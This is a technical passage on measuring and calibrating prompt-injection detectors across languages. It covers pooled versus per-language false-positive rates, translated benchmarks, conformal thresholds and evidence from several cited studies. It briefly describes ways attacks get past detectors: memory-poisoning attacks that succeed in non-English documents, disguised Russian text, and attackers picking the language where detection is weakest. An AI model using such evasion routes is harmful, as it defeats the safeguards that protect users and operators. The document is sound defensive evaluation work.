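The mixture formula for kinds of benign text applies to languages too. If language L makes up a share w_L of the benign traffic, the overall FPR is

FPR = Σ w_L · FPR_L

An English-only benchmark measures only the English term, FPR_E. Every other rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate has these limits:

w_E · FPR_E ≤ FPR ≤ w_E · FPR_E + (1 − w_E)

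If 5% of traffic is non-English and the FPR on English is 1%, the overall FPR is between 0.95% and 5.95%, depending on the non-English FPR. The width of this range equals the non-English share of traffic, so a larger English benchmark can't narrow it. The table keeps the English FPR at 1%.

| Non-English share | Lowest overall FPR | Highest overall FPR | Highest non-English FPR if the overall rate must stay within 2% |
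|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 1.99% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.95% | 5.95% | 21% |
| 20% | 0.80% | 20.8% | 6% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50.5% | 3% |

Rassul and Rashid measured a false positive rate of 97.5% on harmless Kurdish text for one detector and 0% for another.

An operator can estimate the non-English share of traffic by running language-identification software on an unlabelled sample. If the share is 1%, an English benchmark nearly determines the overall rate, but it gives no information about the rate for the people who write that 1%.

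### What a pooled rate hides

Suppose the 5% of non-English traffic has an FPR of 37%, the rate if all its scores are two standard deviations higher than in English. Out of 10,000 harmless texts, the detector flags 95 of the 9,500 in English and 185 of the 500 in other languages. The pooled FPR is 2.8%, which many operators might accept, but about two thirds of the false alarms affect the users who send that 5% of the traffic.

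A pooled random sample of 1,000 harmless texts would include about 50 that are not in English, and the detector would flag about 18 of them. Fifty texts are too few to estimate the false positive rate for non-English text precisely, but splitting the results by language would show that it is high.

A multilingual benchmark can hide the same failure, and its average also depends on its mix of languages. If a benchmark has equal numbers of texts in eight languages, and the FPR is 1% in seven of them and 37% in the eighth, the average is 5.5%, which is not the rate in any of the languages or in the operator's traffic.

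### Which languages the tests and products cover

Much of the evidence on injection detectors comes from English text. AgentDojo's tasks and τ-bench's records are in English. NotInject has some multilingual prompts but no separate error rates for them.

The multilingual test in *Hidden in Memory* measures whether an attack succeeds. With GPT-5.5, the stronger of two English attacks still planted its false memory in 99.5% of cases when the surrounding document was in another language. The test does not measure how often a detector would flag the same document without the attack.

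Developers document their detectors' language coverage more explicitly than their error rates. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, which describes the detector called ProtectAI v2 above, lists English as the only language and states that the model does not handle non-English prompts. Rassul and Rashid's Kurdish test was therefore outside the detector's stated scope. The warning is fair, but an operator can't tell from it whether the detector will pass unsupported text or block nearly all of it.

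Microsoft sells an injection detector, Prompt Shields, as a cloud service. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation listed eight languages on which the company had specifically trained and tested the detector: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. It said that quality could vary in other languages and that customers should always do their own testing. Microsoft's product page lists the same eight languages for its Content Safety models in general.

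A newer Microsoft page about Prompt Shields, dated June 2026, lists no languages and gives no error rates. To handle false positives, Microsoft suggests logging flagged inputs instead of blocking them, or exempting trusted sources from document scanning. Logging would at least let an operator count flags by language before blocking any users.

Even for a supported language such as Japanese, customers know only that Microsoft "trained and tested" the detector in that language. They don't know how many harmless Japanese texts the test contained or how many of them the detector flagged.

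### An AUROC in place of a false-positive rate

Meta's model card *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* reports results on a private benchmark for the first Prompt Guard and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2.

| Model | AUROC, English | TPR at 1% FPR, English | AUROC, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 |

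The larger model scores well on multilingual AUROC, but AUROC is again a poor guide to detection at a low FPR. In English, Prompt Guard 1 and the 22M model differ by only 0.008 in AUROC but by 67 percentage points in TPR.

An AUROC does set a lower limit on the TPR at 1% FPR. If that TPR is t, the first hundredth of the curve contributes at most 0.01t to the area and the rest at most 0.99, so

AUROC ≤ 0.99 + 0.01t

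For an AUROC of 0.995, t must be at least 50%, so the larger model catches between half and all of the multilingual attacks at 1% FPR. For the smaller model's AUROC of 0.942, the formula gives no lower bound above zero.

Even that range assumes a threshold chosen on the multilingual data. An operator who keeps the English threshold needs the multilingual FPR at that threshold, which can't be determined from the AUROC because the AUROC doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount.

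It is also slightly unclear which languages the figure covers. According to the card, Meta evaluated attack detection in English and seven other languages (French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai). *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's paper on the system that includes Prompt Guard 2, describes the multilingual test as the English one machine-translated into eight additional languages. Whichever count is right, one AUROC for the whole set can't show in which language the detector performs worst.

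Meta once published a multilingual false-positive rate (FPR). *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports an FPR for the first Prompt Guard of 3.9% on prompts from outside its training sources, and 5.3% on a version of that set with attacks machine-translated into 15 more languages. The paper mentions translating only the attacks, but the FPR depends only on the harmless prompts and the threshold, so at least one of those must have changed too.

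The 5.3% false positive rate is more useful than an AUROC, but it is still an average across languages. With equal numbers of harmless prompts in 16 languages, it could mean that nearly all the languages have rates close to 5%, or that 15 have a rate of 3.9% and one has a rate of 26%.

According to its developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta trained the larger model on both English and non-English attacks and suggests the smaller one for developers who deal only with English. The model card lists harmless web text and user prompts among the training data but does not give their languages. If the harmless text was mostly English, the detector could have learned to associate other languages with attacks, as an early version of HaloGuard did. Rassul and Rashid's 0% FPR in Kurdish and Arabic is only weak evidence against this, because the detector flagged almost nothing in any language.

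### What translation changes

Translating an English benchmark is an obvious and inexpensive way to cover other languages, and in principle it keeps the topics and labels the same. But the resulting benchmark contains translated text, while an operator's users mostly write directly in their own language.

Alanova and colleagues left their machine translations uncorrected because, they argued, real attackers would do the same. This reasoning applies to the attacks but not to the harmless prompts, because someone in Moscow who asks a chatbot about train times has no reason to write in English and run the question through a translator. Uncorrected translation may therefore be reasonable for estimating the TPR but not the FPR.

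Translation can also remove what made a harmless text difficult. A translator of NotInject's sentences would replace a trigger word such as "ignore" with whatever word suits the meaning, and that word may not appear in attacks in the other language. A translated test can also miss harmless sentences that are difficult only in the other language. For example, the Spanish verb "ignorar" often means "not to know", so Spanish speakers use it in harmless sentences that translating an English test about ignoring things would not produce.

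Translation errors can also make a benchmark's labels wrong. Zhang and colleagues found serious errors in MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages that was supposed to have professional-quality translations by native speakers. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and in another, drugging a drink had become stealing it. If a detector of harmful requests passes the question about warming a car, the benchmark counts a miss, although the detector was right.

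Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so about 11% had some defect. (The study concerns language models' refusals of harmful requests and did not test injection detectors.)

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much harder each prompt is in another language than in English. Bad translation had little effect on the average, and translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the estimates. The effect was concentrated in outliers. Of the 50 most extreme cases, 6 were severe mistranslations, compared with about 2 expected by chance.

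Outliers affect a threshold more than an average, because a threshold depends on the few highest scores. Suppose translation garbles 40 of 1,000 harmless texts. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on about the ten highest scores, so if a detector scores garbled text highly, translation errors would determine its threshold almost entirely. That threshold would be too high for ordinary text in the language, and the detector would miss attacks. Whether detectors score garbled text highly is an open question.

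Translation also copies errors in the English original into every other language. A language model rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details. Across ten languages, that makes 450 doubtful labels out of 3,150, although the benchmark still has only 315 independent prompts.

### What even a perfect translation leaves out

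Native speakers also examined 30 extreme cases with flawless translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these prompts mentioned the FBI or US social security numbers, and others sounded less threatening or more formal in the new language. Zhang and colleagues treat such mismatches as only a plausible cause of the outliers, because 30 cases are too few to confirm it.

A translated benign set also lacks local content. Its emails have American addresses, dates and job titles in Thai or Arabic sentences, without the local forms of address, identity numbers, tax documents or bank notices that an assistant in Bangkok or Cairo would read every day. Liu found that labels and markup alone can change a detector's FPR several-fold in English, so local formats could matter just as much in other languages.

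Machine-translated benchmarks also lack mixed-language text. People switch languages within a message, write Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, and leave product names and error messages in English. Machine translation usually turns an English sentence into a sentence in one language and script, so a benchmark of such sentences can't show how well a detector works on this kind of writing.

Natively written tests can be hard to compare across languages. According to Zhang and colleagues, LinguaSafe, a safety benchmark in 12 languages, includes some native prompts, but these have no matched counterparts in the other languages. A higher FPR on the native prompts could therefore come from their topic rather than their language. Zhang and colleagues call for a safety benchmark that is natively written, comparable across languages and unambiguous, and they know of no dataset that is all three.

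### MIPIAD: English and machine-translated Bangla

Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026), in *MIPIAD*, built a test of indirect injection with both attacks and harmless material in two languages. They took emails, tables, questions with source passages, abstracts and code from the BIPIA benchmark and translated them into Bangla with NLLB-200, an open translation model. They then inserted attacks at the start, middle or end of each text. They kept each text and its translation together in either the training data or the test data, and tested on attack categories that do not appear in training.

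Muhtadi and Tazwar's main detector, XLPID, is a fine-tuned language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A hybrid version combines its score with one based on short character sequences. They also report "cross-lingual parity", which is 1 minus the difference between the F1 scores in English and Bangla.

The published results don't include false-positive rates (FPRs), but these can be calculated from the precision and TPR once the ratio of attacks to benign samples is known. The text describes about ten attacks for each benign sample, but the results imply 2.5. One detector flagged every input, so its precision of 71.4% must be the share of attacks in the test set. The published accuracies also match the ratio of 2.5, and the FPRs in the table are based on it.

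| Detector | TPR | FPR (calculated) | F1 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 98.6% | 93% | 0.836 | 0.999 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, English only | 100% | 100% | 0.833 | 0.998 |
| XLPID | 97.9% | 53% | 0.894 | 0.932 |
| Hybrid | 89.2% | 11% | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| Boosting ensemble | 86.5% | 7% | 0.913 | 0.948 |
| Character sequences (SVM) | 64.9% | 10% | 0.769 | 0.982 |

XLPID flags about half of all harmless texts but still has an F1 of 0.89, because attacks outnumber harmless texts. The detector with the best parity score flags 93% of harmless texts, regardless of language. Muhtadi and Tazwar caution that a model that fails equally in both languages gets a perfect parity score.

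A small F1 gap can also hide a large difference in false alarms. Suppose the hybrid has the same TPR in both languages, and each language supplies half of the harmless texts. An FPR of 0% in English and 23% in Bangla would then fit the pooled 11%, and the two F1 scores would differ by only about 4 points, compared with the reported 5. The published averages are therefore consistent both with nearly all the false alarms being in Bangla and with an even split between the languages.

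In a separate test on seven language models, the hybrid's warnings reduced the average attack success rate from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bangla. The models' usefulness on harmless inputs hardly changed despite the detector's 11% FPR, which makes sense because a flag only added a security notice to the model's instructions and blocked nothing.

Muhtadi and Tazwar acknowledge most of the limits. The attacks all come from BIPIA's templates, the translations may express instructions less faithfully than a Bangla speaker would, and translated text may contain wording that makes classification easier. They also warn that a 1% false positive rate would flag the overwhelming majority of legitimate queries, but it would flag only 1% of them. They probably mean that most flags would be false alarms when attacks are rare.

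### Where an English or translated test is enough

An operator whose traffic is all English loses nothing by testing only in English, because other languages have zero weight in the sum across languages. The choice of benign text still matters, because the FPR on chat prompts does not reliably predict the FPR on tool outputs in any language.

An English test can also be enough to reject a detector. Protect AI tested ProtectAI v2 on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training and reported an accuracy of 95.25%, a precision of 91.59% and a TPR of 99.74%. These figures imply that the detector flagged about 920 of about 9,900 harmless prompts, an FPR of 9.3%. If 95% of an operator's harmless traffic resembles those prompts, the overall FPR is at least 8.9%, however well the detector does on the rest. An operator with a limit of 1% can therefore reject the detector at the threshold used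 in the test without collecting Kurdish emails.

Translated tests are good for exposing problems because they use the same text in each language. For example, *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three language models on a related task, with 170 legitimate emails in English and in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi translations.

| Model | FPR, English | Mean FPR, three translations |
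|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 is clearly the best choice in English, where it raises a quarter as many false alarms as GPT-4o, but in translation it raises nearly twice as many as GPT-4o. In Bangla alone it flagged 52 of the 170 emails, compared with 4 of the English originals. That difference is far too large to be chance, and it can't come from the topics, which are the same in both languages.

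The translation itself might explain the increase, however. Clumsy wording is a familiar sign of phishing, so a model could flag a badly translated email for the same reason a careful person would. Testing the model on legitimate emails written by Bangla speakers would show how much of the increase remains when the wording is natural.

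## How can one detector be calibrated for several languages?

An operator can use one threshold for all languages, set a separate threshold for each language, or change the text or the model so that scores in different languages become more alike. These options differ in how much benign text they need and how many injections they miss. The table assumes twenty languages, a 1% FPR target and conformal calibration, which needs at least 99 benign inputs per threshold.

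| Option | How it works | Fewest benign inputs to set thresholds | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled threshold | One threshold comes from a mixture of all the languages | 99 in total | More misses in languages with low scores |
| Threshold per language | Software identifies the language, and the detector applies that language's threshold | 1,980 | Varies with how well the detector ranks texts in each language |
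| Strictest threshold | The operator works out all twenty thresholds and uses the highest everywhere | 1,980 | More misses in every other language |
| Translation | An English detector scores an English translation | 99, or 1,980 to check every source language | Misses whatever the translation loses |
| Detector per language | Developers train twenty detectors, each with its own threshold | 1,980, plus training data | Depends on the training data in each language |
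| Retraining | Developers train one detector on benign and injected text in every language | Training data, then any sample above | Can improve the ranking itself |

### What each kind of threshold costs

The normal model from the discussion of score shifts allows a direct comparison. In that model, injected scores average 3 standard deviations above benign ones, and all scores in a second language are 2 standard deviations higher than in English.

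| Threshold | English FPR | English TPR | Second language FPR | Second language TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set on English only | 1% | 75% | 37% | 99.6% |
| Pooled, 95% English | 0.2% | 52% | 17% | 98% |
| Pooled, half English | under 0.01% | 15% | 2% | 83% |
| One per language | 1% | 75% | 1% | 75% |
| Strictest of the two | under 0.01% | 9% | 1% | 75% |

Each pooled threshold meets the 1% target on its own mixture of languages, but neither meets it in the second language alone. A pooled threshold limits only the average FPR, weighted by each language's share of the calibration sample, so the operator can change every rate in the table by collecting more samples in one language.

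Separate thresholds cost nothing here because the detector ranks injections equally well in both languages. The formal version is group-conditional conformal calibration, which applies the earlier rank formula to each language separately. With n_L benign inputs in language L, the operator takes the score of rank

k_L = ⌈(n_L + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold t_L. If the calibration inputs and future benign inputs in that language are exchangeable, then

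P(s(X) > t_L | benign input in language L) ≤ α

for every language. The languages don't have to resemble each other. The overall FPR is also at most α, whatever the mix of traffic, because it is a weighted average of the separate rates.

The guarantee again holds only on average over possible calibration samples. With 99 inputs per language and independent samples, the highest of the twenty FPRs has a median of 3.4%.

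The detector can apply the strictest threshold without identifying the language of each text. However, this threshold lowers the TPR when scores differ a lot between languages, as the table shows. Small samples also lower the TPR, even when the languages don't differ at all. With 99 inputs in each of twenty languages, every t_L is the highest score in its sample, so the strictest threshold is the highest of all 1,980 scores. The expected FPR is then about 0.05% instead of 1%, and the TPR in the example falls from 75% to about 39%.

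### How much benign text twenty languages need

Showing that the thresholds work requires fresh benign text. To support a claim that the FPR is under 1%, each language needs 299 inputs without a false alarm, which comes to 5,980 inputs for twenty languages.

Each of the twenty claims still has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the true FPR were 1% in every language, the chance of a clean result in at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction makes all twenty claims hold together with 95% confidence by allowing each only a twentieth of the 5%:

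0.99^n ≤ 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so n ≥ 597

The total is 11,940 inputs, about twice as many as before. The number required per language grows slowly as more languages are added, and a hundred languages would take 757 inputs each.

Requiring zero false alarms is even less practical for twenty languages than for one. A detector with a true FPR of 0.1% in every language, a tenth of the 1% limit, would process all 5,980 inputs without a false alarm only about one time in 400. With 3,000 inputs per language, the operator can allow up to 15 false alarms in each and still claim jointly that the FPR is below the limit in all twenty. The same detector would almost certainly pass this test, but the test requires 60,000 benign inputs.

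If a detector raises no false alarms on ten inputs in one language, the upper limit on its FPR in that language is 26%. Pooling twenty such languages gives 200 inputs and lowers the limit to 1.5%, but only for the average FPR. The FPR could still be 26% in one language and 0% in the other nineteen, because the average would then be 1.3%.

### Global and per-language thresholds in a watermark study

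Watermark detectors have a similar calibration problem. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a language model's output so that software can recognise the text as machine-written. A false positive here is unwatermarked text that the detector flags.

*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) compares a shared threshold with per-language thresholds in eleven languages. The study combined six kinds of watermark with three language models and collected 500 unwatermarked texts per language for each model. The shared threshold was calibrated on all eleven languages pooled, and both kinds of threshold were set to target a 1% false positive rate.

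In the first experiment, the models continued sentences that had the same meaning in every language. Per-language thresholds changed the average TPR by less than one percentage point in 12 of the 18 combinations, but raised it from 21.5% to 79.4% for the XSIR watermark on the model Qwen. The rate for English rose from 17% to about 69%, and nine other languages also gained, but Hindi fell by 29 points from 82%.

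Hindi's TPR fell under its own threshold because that threshold was higher than the shared one. The shared threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of unwatermarked Hindi texts. Hindi supplied 500 of the 5,500 pooled texts, so its FPR could have been as high as 11% while the pooled rate was 1%. High scores in one language probably raised the shared threshold for the other ten.

The detector also failed, for a different reason, with a watermark called Unigram on the model Gemma. It caught nothing in any language at the shared threshold, even though its AUROC averaged 0.986. Per-language thresholds raised the average TPR to 79.9%, but the TPR for Hindi and Vietnamese stayed at zero. Gemma had sometimes continued a sentence in the wrong language, and those texts had raised the threshold. Nemecek and colleagues got a better result by removing them from the calibration sample, which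 lowered the shared threshold from 14.14 to 4.53 and raised the TPR to 98.7%.

In the second experiment, chat versions of the models answered prompts written by native speakers. The average TPR at the shared threshold was below 70% in 16 of 18 combinations. Per-language thresholds changed that average by less than five points in 14 of the 18. For the DIP watermark on Gemma, they raised the average TPR only from 19.6% to 20.5%, because the watermarked and unwatermarked scores overlapped too much for a new threshold to help. Nemecek and colleagues consider the low TPR mostly a calibration problem because the AUROC almost always stayed above 0.5, but that only shows that the detectors did better than chance.

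This study used the same 500 texts to set each threshold and to calculate its FPR, so the 1% FPR may not hold for new text. Only about five of the 500 lie above a per-language threshold, so the FPR on new text could easily be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2%. Small differences in TPR between languages may therefore come from chance in where the thresholds fell.

### The highest of four thresholds

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, tested the strictest-threshold rule on kinds of text rather than languages. Their watermark is in a model's weights, so that a developer can recognise text from a stolen copy. Innocent text can come from people, from the unwatermarked model, from other models, or from a harmlessly retrained version of the same model.

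The threshold was first set using only text from the unwatermarked model, which is the easiest text to collect. These are the false positive rates on two models, for a target of 1%.

| Innocent text | OLMoE | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| The unwatermarked model's own text | about 0.9% | about 0.9% |
| Text by people | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Another family of models | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Harmlessly retrained model | 4.5% | 3.2% |

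They then set a threshold on each of the four sources and used the highest threshold. With about 1,000 texts per source to calibrate and another 1,000 to test, the FPRs on the last three sources were between 0.4% and 1.3% across eight models. Some exceeded 1% because each threshold depends on only about ten texts. The source with the highest threshold also varied between versions of the watermark, so an operator can't calibrate only on the source that seems hardest.

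te Lintelo and colleagues describe the cost in detection as modest. The averages of the four sets of scores were all near zero, and their standard deviations ranged only from about 0.9 to 1.3, so the four thresholds must have been fairly close together. For languages, the cost could be much larger. The earlier example lost nearly all of its English detection because scores in the other language were two standard deviations higher.

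### Translating everything into English first

*Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for injections and jailbreaks that translates every non-English prompt into English before scoring it. A trained classifier scores the English text, a second model estimates whether it is harmful, and a search compares it with known harmful and safe prompts. The system adds the three scores with fixed weights and blocks the prompt if the total reaches a threshold. Uncertain cases go to a human reviewer.

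An operator who translates input into English before running the detector needs only one detector and one threshold. But a threshold set on English text is right for translations only if they score like text originally written in English. Translation artefacts could shift the scores, so the operator still has to run benign text from each source language through the translator and the detector and count the false alarms.

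Hasan and colleagues report FPRs for five languages, with four language models behind the detector.

| Language | Reported FPR |
|---|---|
| English | 0.6%, 0.8% and 1.1% |
| French | 1.0% and 1.2% |
| Spanish | 0.9% and 1.4% |
| Arabic | 1.5% and 2.0% |
| Hindi | 2.1% |

The developers reported these figures themselves. If the figures are accurate, the translation step keeps the FPR within a narrow range, whereas ProtectAI v2's FPR jumped to 75% in Arabic. However, the paper does not report how many harmless prompts were tested in each language or where they came from. A rate of 2.0% has an upper bound of about 6% if two of 100 prompts were flagged, and about 3% if 20 of 1,000 were. If the Arabic prompts were translated from English, translating them back would produce text unusually close to the English that the detector was built for.

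Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. The FPR is about 0.03% in the main test, but the lowest English rate in the language test is twenty times higher. The text gives a detection rate above 96% for every combination of language and model, but the table gives 94.3% for Arabic with Mistral 7B. The English FPR also changes with the language model behind the detector, which is odd because the detector can screen a prompt before the model receives it. This would make sense if each model was tested on different prompts, or if the detector also checked the model's answers.

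The classifier was also trained and tested on texts cut to at most 64 tokens, so the results may hold for short prompts but provide little evidence about emails or web pages. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that translation may lose an attack's meaning in rare or heavily mixed languages, and that a threshold tuned on one dataset may not suit other traffic.

A useful independent test would run the detector on harmless Arabic messages written by Arabic speakers, with and without the translation step, and then do the same with Arabic attacks. This would show how many false alarms translation prevents and how many injections it causes the detector to miss.

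### A separate detector for each language

A detector that handles one language can learn that language's ordinary phrases and trigger words. YATAV-ENT's *English Prompt Injection Detector* is one such detector, and its developer page recommends using it with a sister model for Korean when the input is multilingual.

The page reports an FPR of 0%, but this comes from 80 borderline cases and so has an upper bound of 3.7%. It also reports an accuracy of 99.53%, a precision of 99.31% and a TPR of 99.54% on 7,390 internal test texts. Those figures imply about 21 false alarms on about 4,370 harmless texts, a rate of 0.5%, which is still low but is a better guide than the 0%.

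The documentation page *Jasper* covers two more downloadable detectors, one built on a German language model and the other on an English language model. It recommends that developers choose the model that matches the language of their prompts. The German model is the default, so a developer who overlooks this advice could screen English traffic with it.

The page also gives an FPR of 84.2% on NotInject, but not which of the two models produced it, so an operator can't use this rate to choose between them. No whole number of flags out of NotInject's 339 prompts gives this rate, so the test probably used a different number of prompts.

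Sending a text to the wrong detector can be worse than applying the wrong threshold to a multilingual one, because the detector may never have seen the language in training. Running every detector on every text avoids having to choose one, but any of them can then raise a false alarm. Twenty detectors with a 1% FPR each could together flag up to 20% of benign texts. The total could be higher if their FPRs rise on the nineteen languages each was not calibrated on.

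### Retraining on benign and harmful text

Training a detector on both attacks and benign text in every language can stop it from treating a writing system as a sign of attack. HaloGuard's developers tried this approach. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) applies the same idea to altered text. Its guard screens Russian and English text for harmful content and jailbreaks as well as injections, so only some of its errors involve injection.

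Attackers sometimes disguise Russian text by writing it in Latin letters, inserting symbols or typing it with an English keyboard layout. Oblakov and colleagues altered both harmful and benign examples in eight ways, which produced about 39,000 of the 464,000 training texts. Where possible, they also paired each harmful example with a benign one on the same subject.

| Benign test text | Number | FPR |
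|---|---|---|
| Russian requests, unaltered | 4,234 | 1.6% |
| The 450 of those requests chosen for alteration, unaltered | 450 | 5.3% |
| Altered versions of the 450 | 3,599 | 13.9% |
| Altered versions typed with the wrong keyboard layout | about 450 | 26.2% |
| English requests from Aegis 2.0 | 905 | 15.9% |
| Russian replies from a model, development set | 884 | 4.3% |
| Russian replies from a model, reserved set | 71 | 56.3% |

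Alteration raised the FPR from 5.3% to 13.9%. The 5.3% baseline is fairer than 1.6%, because the other unaltered requests were much easier. Users make some of these alterations by accident, such as when they forget to switch keyboard layouts. Writing in capital letters, which the training did not include, gave an FPR of 17.3%.

These results don't show how much the altered benign examples helped, because Oblakov and colleagues did not train a matching guard on altered harmful text alone. They tried several other mixtures of training data, but none removed the trade-off between catching altered attacks and avoiding false alarms on altered benign text.

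The guard uses a threshold of 0.5 in both languages. Its AUROC was 0.888 on the English test and at least 0.973 on the Russian ones, so it ranked texts less well in English, and a new threshold could not fully close the gap. The English and Russian prompts also differ in subject, so language may not be the only reason.

Results on the reserved set show how much a guard's false positive rate can depend on the test data. The developers used the other sets to make decisions during development, but ran the finished guard on this one only once. The guard flagged 40 of 71 safe replies (56%), compared with 4.3% before. Even with only 71 texts, the 95% interval starts at 45%, so chance can't explain the difference. Most of it probably comes from the kind of text, since these were role-play replies to attempted jailbreaks.

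### When the language label is wrong

Per-language thresholds depend on software that labels each text with a language. The message "No" could be English, Spanish or Italian, and a Hindi sentence with English product names has no single right label. Even for longer texts, the result can depend on the software's settings. In the watermark study, most texts were about 150 to 200 tokens long. Changing how confident the software had to be, and how much of a text had to be in the expected language, moved the average share of texts that passed from 82.5% to 92.0%. For one combination of language, model and watermark, the share moved by 32 percentage points.

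Conformal calibration can tolerate labelling errors if the operator groups texts by the language label the software assigns and uses the same software and settings in calibration and in use. The guarantee then applies to texts labelled Arabic rather than texts actually written in Arabic. Suppose the software labels 10% of harmless Kurdish messages as Arabic, and the detector flags all of those. If they make up less than 1% of the Arabic-labelled group, that group can still meet its 1% target. But the FPR for harmless Kurdish messages would be about 11%, even if the detector flagged only 1% of the correctly labelled ones.

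Texts that mix languages and texts whose language can't be identified can each form a group with its own benign sample. Until a group has its sample, the operator has to choose between a high threshold, which misses injections, and a low one, which raises false alarms.

### Attackers choose the language, and rare languages lack samples

If each language has its own threshold, the sender of a text can influence which threshold applies by choosing the language. For benign traffic, the operator can average the FPRs across languages, weighted by each language's share of that traffic. The same weighting is wrong for the TPR, because attackers don't have to write in the languages that customers use. If an attacker knows where the detector is weakest, the relevant figure is the lowest TPR in any language that the system accepts. A shared threshold prevents senders from influencing the threshold,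 but the detector can still separate attacks from benign texts poorly in some languages.

Collecting a calibration sample takes a long time for languages that are rare in a system's traffic. If a system receives 10,000 harmless texts a day and 0.1% are in Amharic, collecting 299 Amharic texts takes about 30 days and collecting 597 takes about 60. People who read Amharic also have to check that the texts are harmless. Until the sample is ready, the operator could record flags without blocking anything, or use either the strictest threshold from other languages or the threshold of a related language.

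Only weak evidence supports borrowing a threshold from a related language. Nemecek and colleagues found that differences in watermark detection followed language families more closely than chance would explain. But six of their eight families had only one language, and the study didn't test whether a threshold set in one language keeps the false positive rate on target in a related one. Script predicted the differences even less well than family did.

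### Equal false-positive rates can hide unequal detection

Setting the FPR to 1% in every language does not make the TPRs equal. Suppose injected scores are on average 3 standard deviations above benign ones in English but only 1 above in another language. With an FPR of 1% in both, the detector catches 75% of English injections but only 9% of those in the other language. Alanova and colleagues' detector had a similar gap between English and Chinese with one of their embedding models.

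Lowering the second threshold until the TPR is also 75% would raise that language's FPR to 37%. The operator has to decide which group should bear the errors. Only a detector that is better at ranking attacks above harmless text can reduce both false positives and missed attacks. If an evaluation reports only the equalised FPRs, readers can't see this choice.

### What an evaluation report should state

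An operator can judge whether a reported FPR applies to their own users only if the evaluation report includes the following details:

- **Origin of the benign text.** Who wrote it, when and for what purpose, whether it is native or translated, which translator produced any translations, and how reviewers checked that the texts were harmless.
- **Kind and format.** Whether the texts are chats, documents, tool outputs or memory entries, how much of each text the detector scored, and how many texts the testers left out because of length or errors.
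- **Language labels.** Whether people or software assigned them, which settings the software used, and how the testers handled short and mixed texts.
- **Threshold.** The detector's version, the threshold in each language, the rule and sample that set it, and whether the test used separate data.
- **Detection.** The TPR in each language at that same threshold, with the number and origin of the attacks.
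- **False positives in each language.** The number of benign texts, the number of separate users, sites or tools they came from, the number flagged, and the FPR with a 95% interval or upper bound. A claim about all the languages together needs a correction such as Bonferroni's.

The last item might look like this for an invented detector with a 1% target. The upper bounds have 95% confidence for each language separately, assuming the texts are independent.

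| Language | Benign text | Number | Flagged | FPR | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Customers' emails | 3,000 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Turkish | Customers' emails | 1,200 | 9 | 0.75% | 1.3% |
| Amharic | Translated emails | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% |

Amharic has the lowest measured rate, but that rate is based on the least evidence. The detector may well meet its target of an FPR under 1% in all three languages, but these counts don't establish that it does in any of them.
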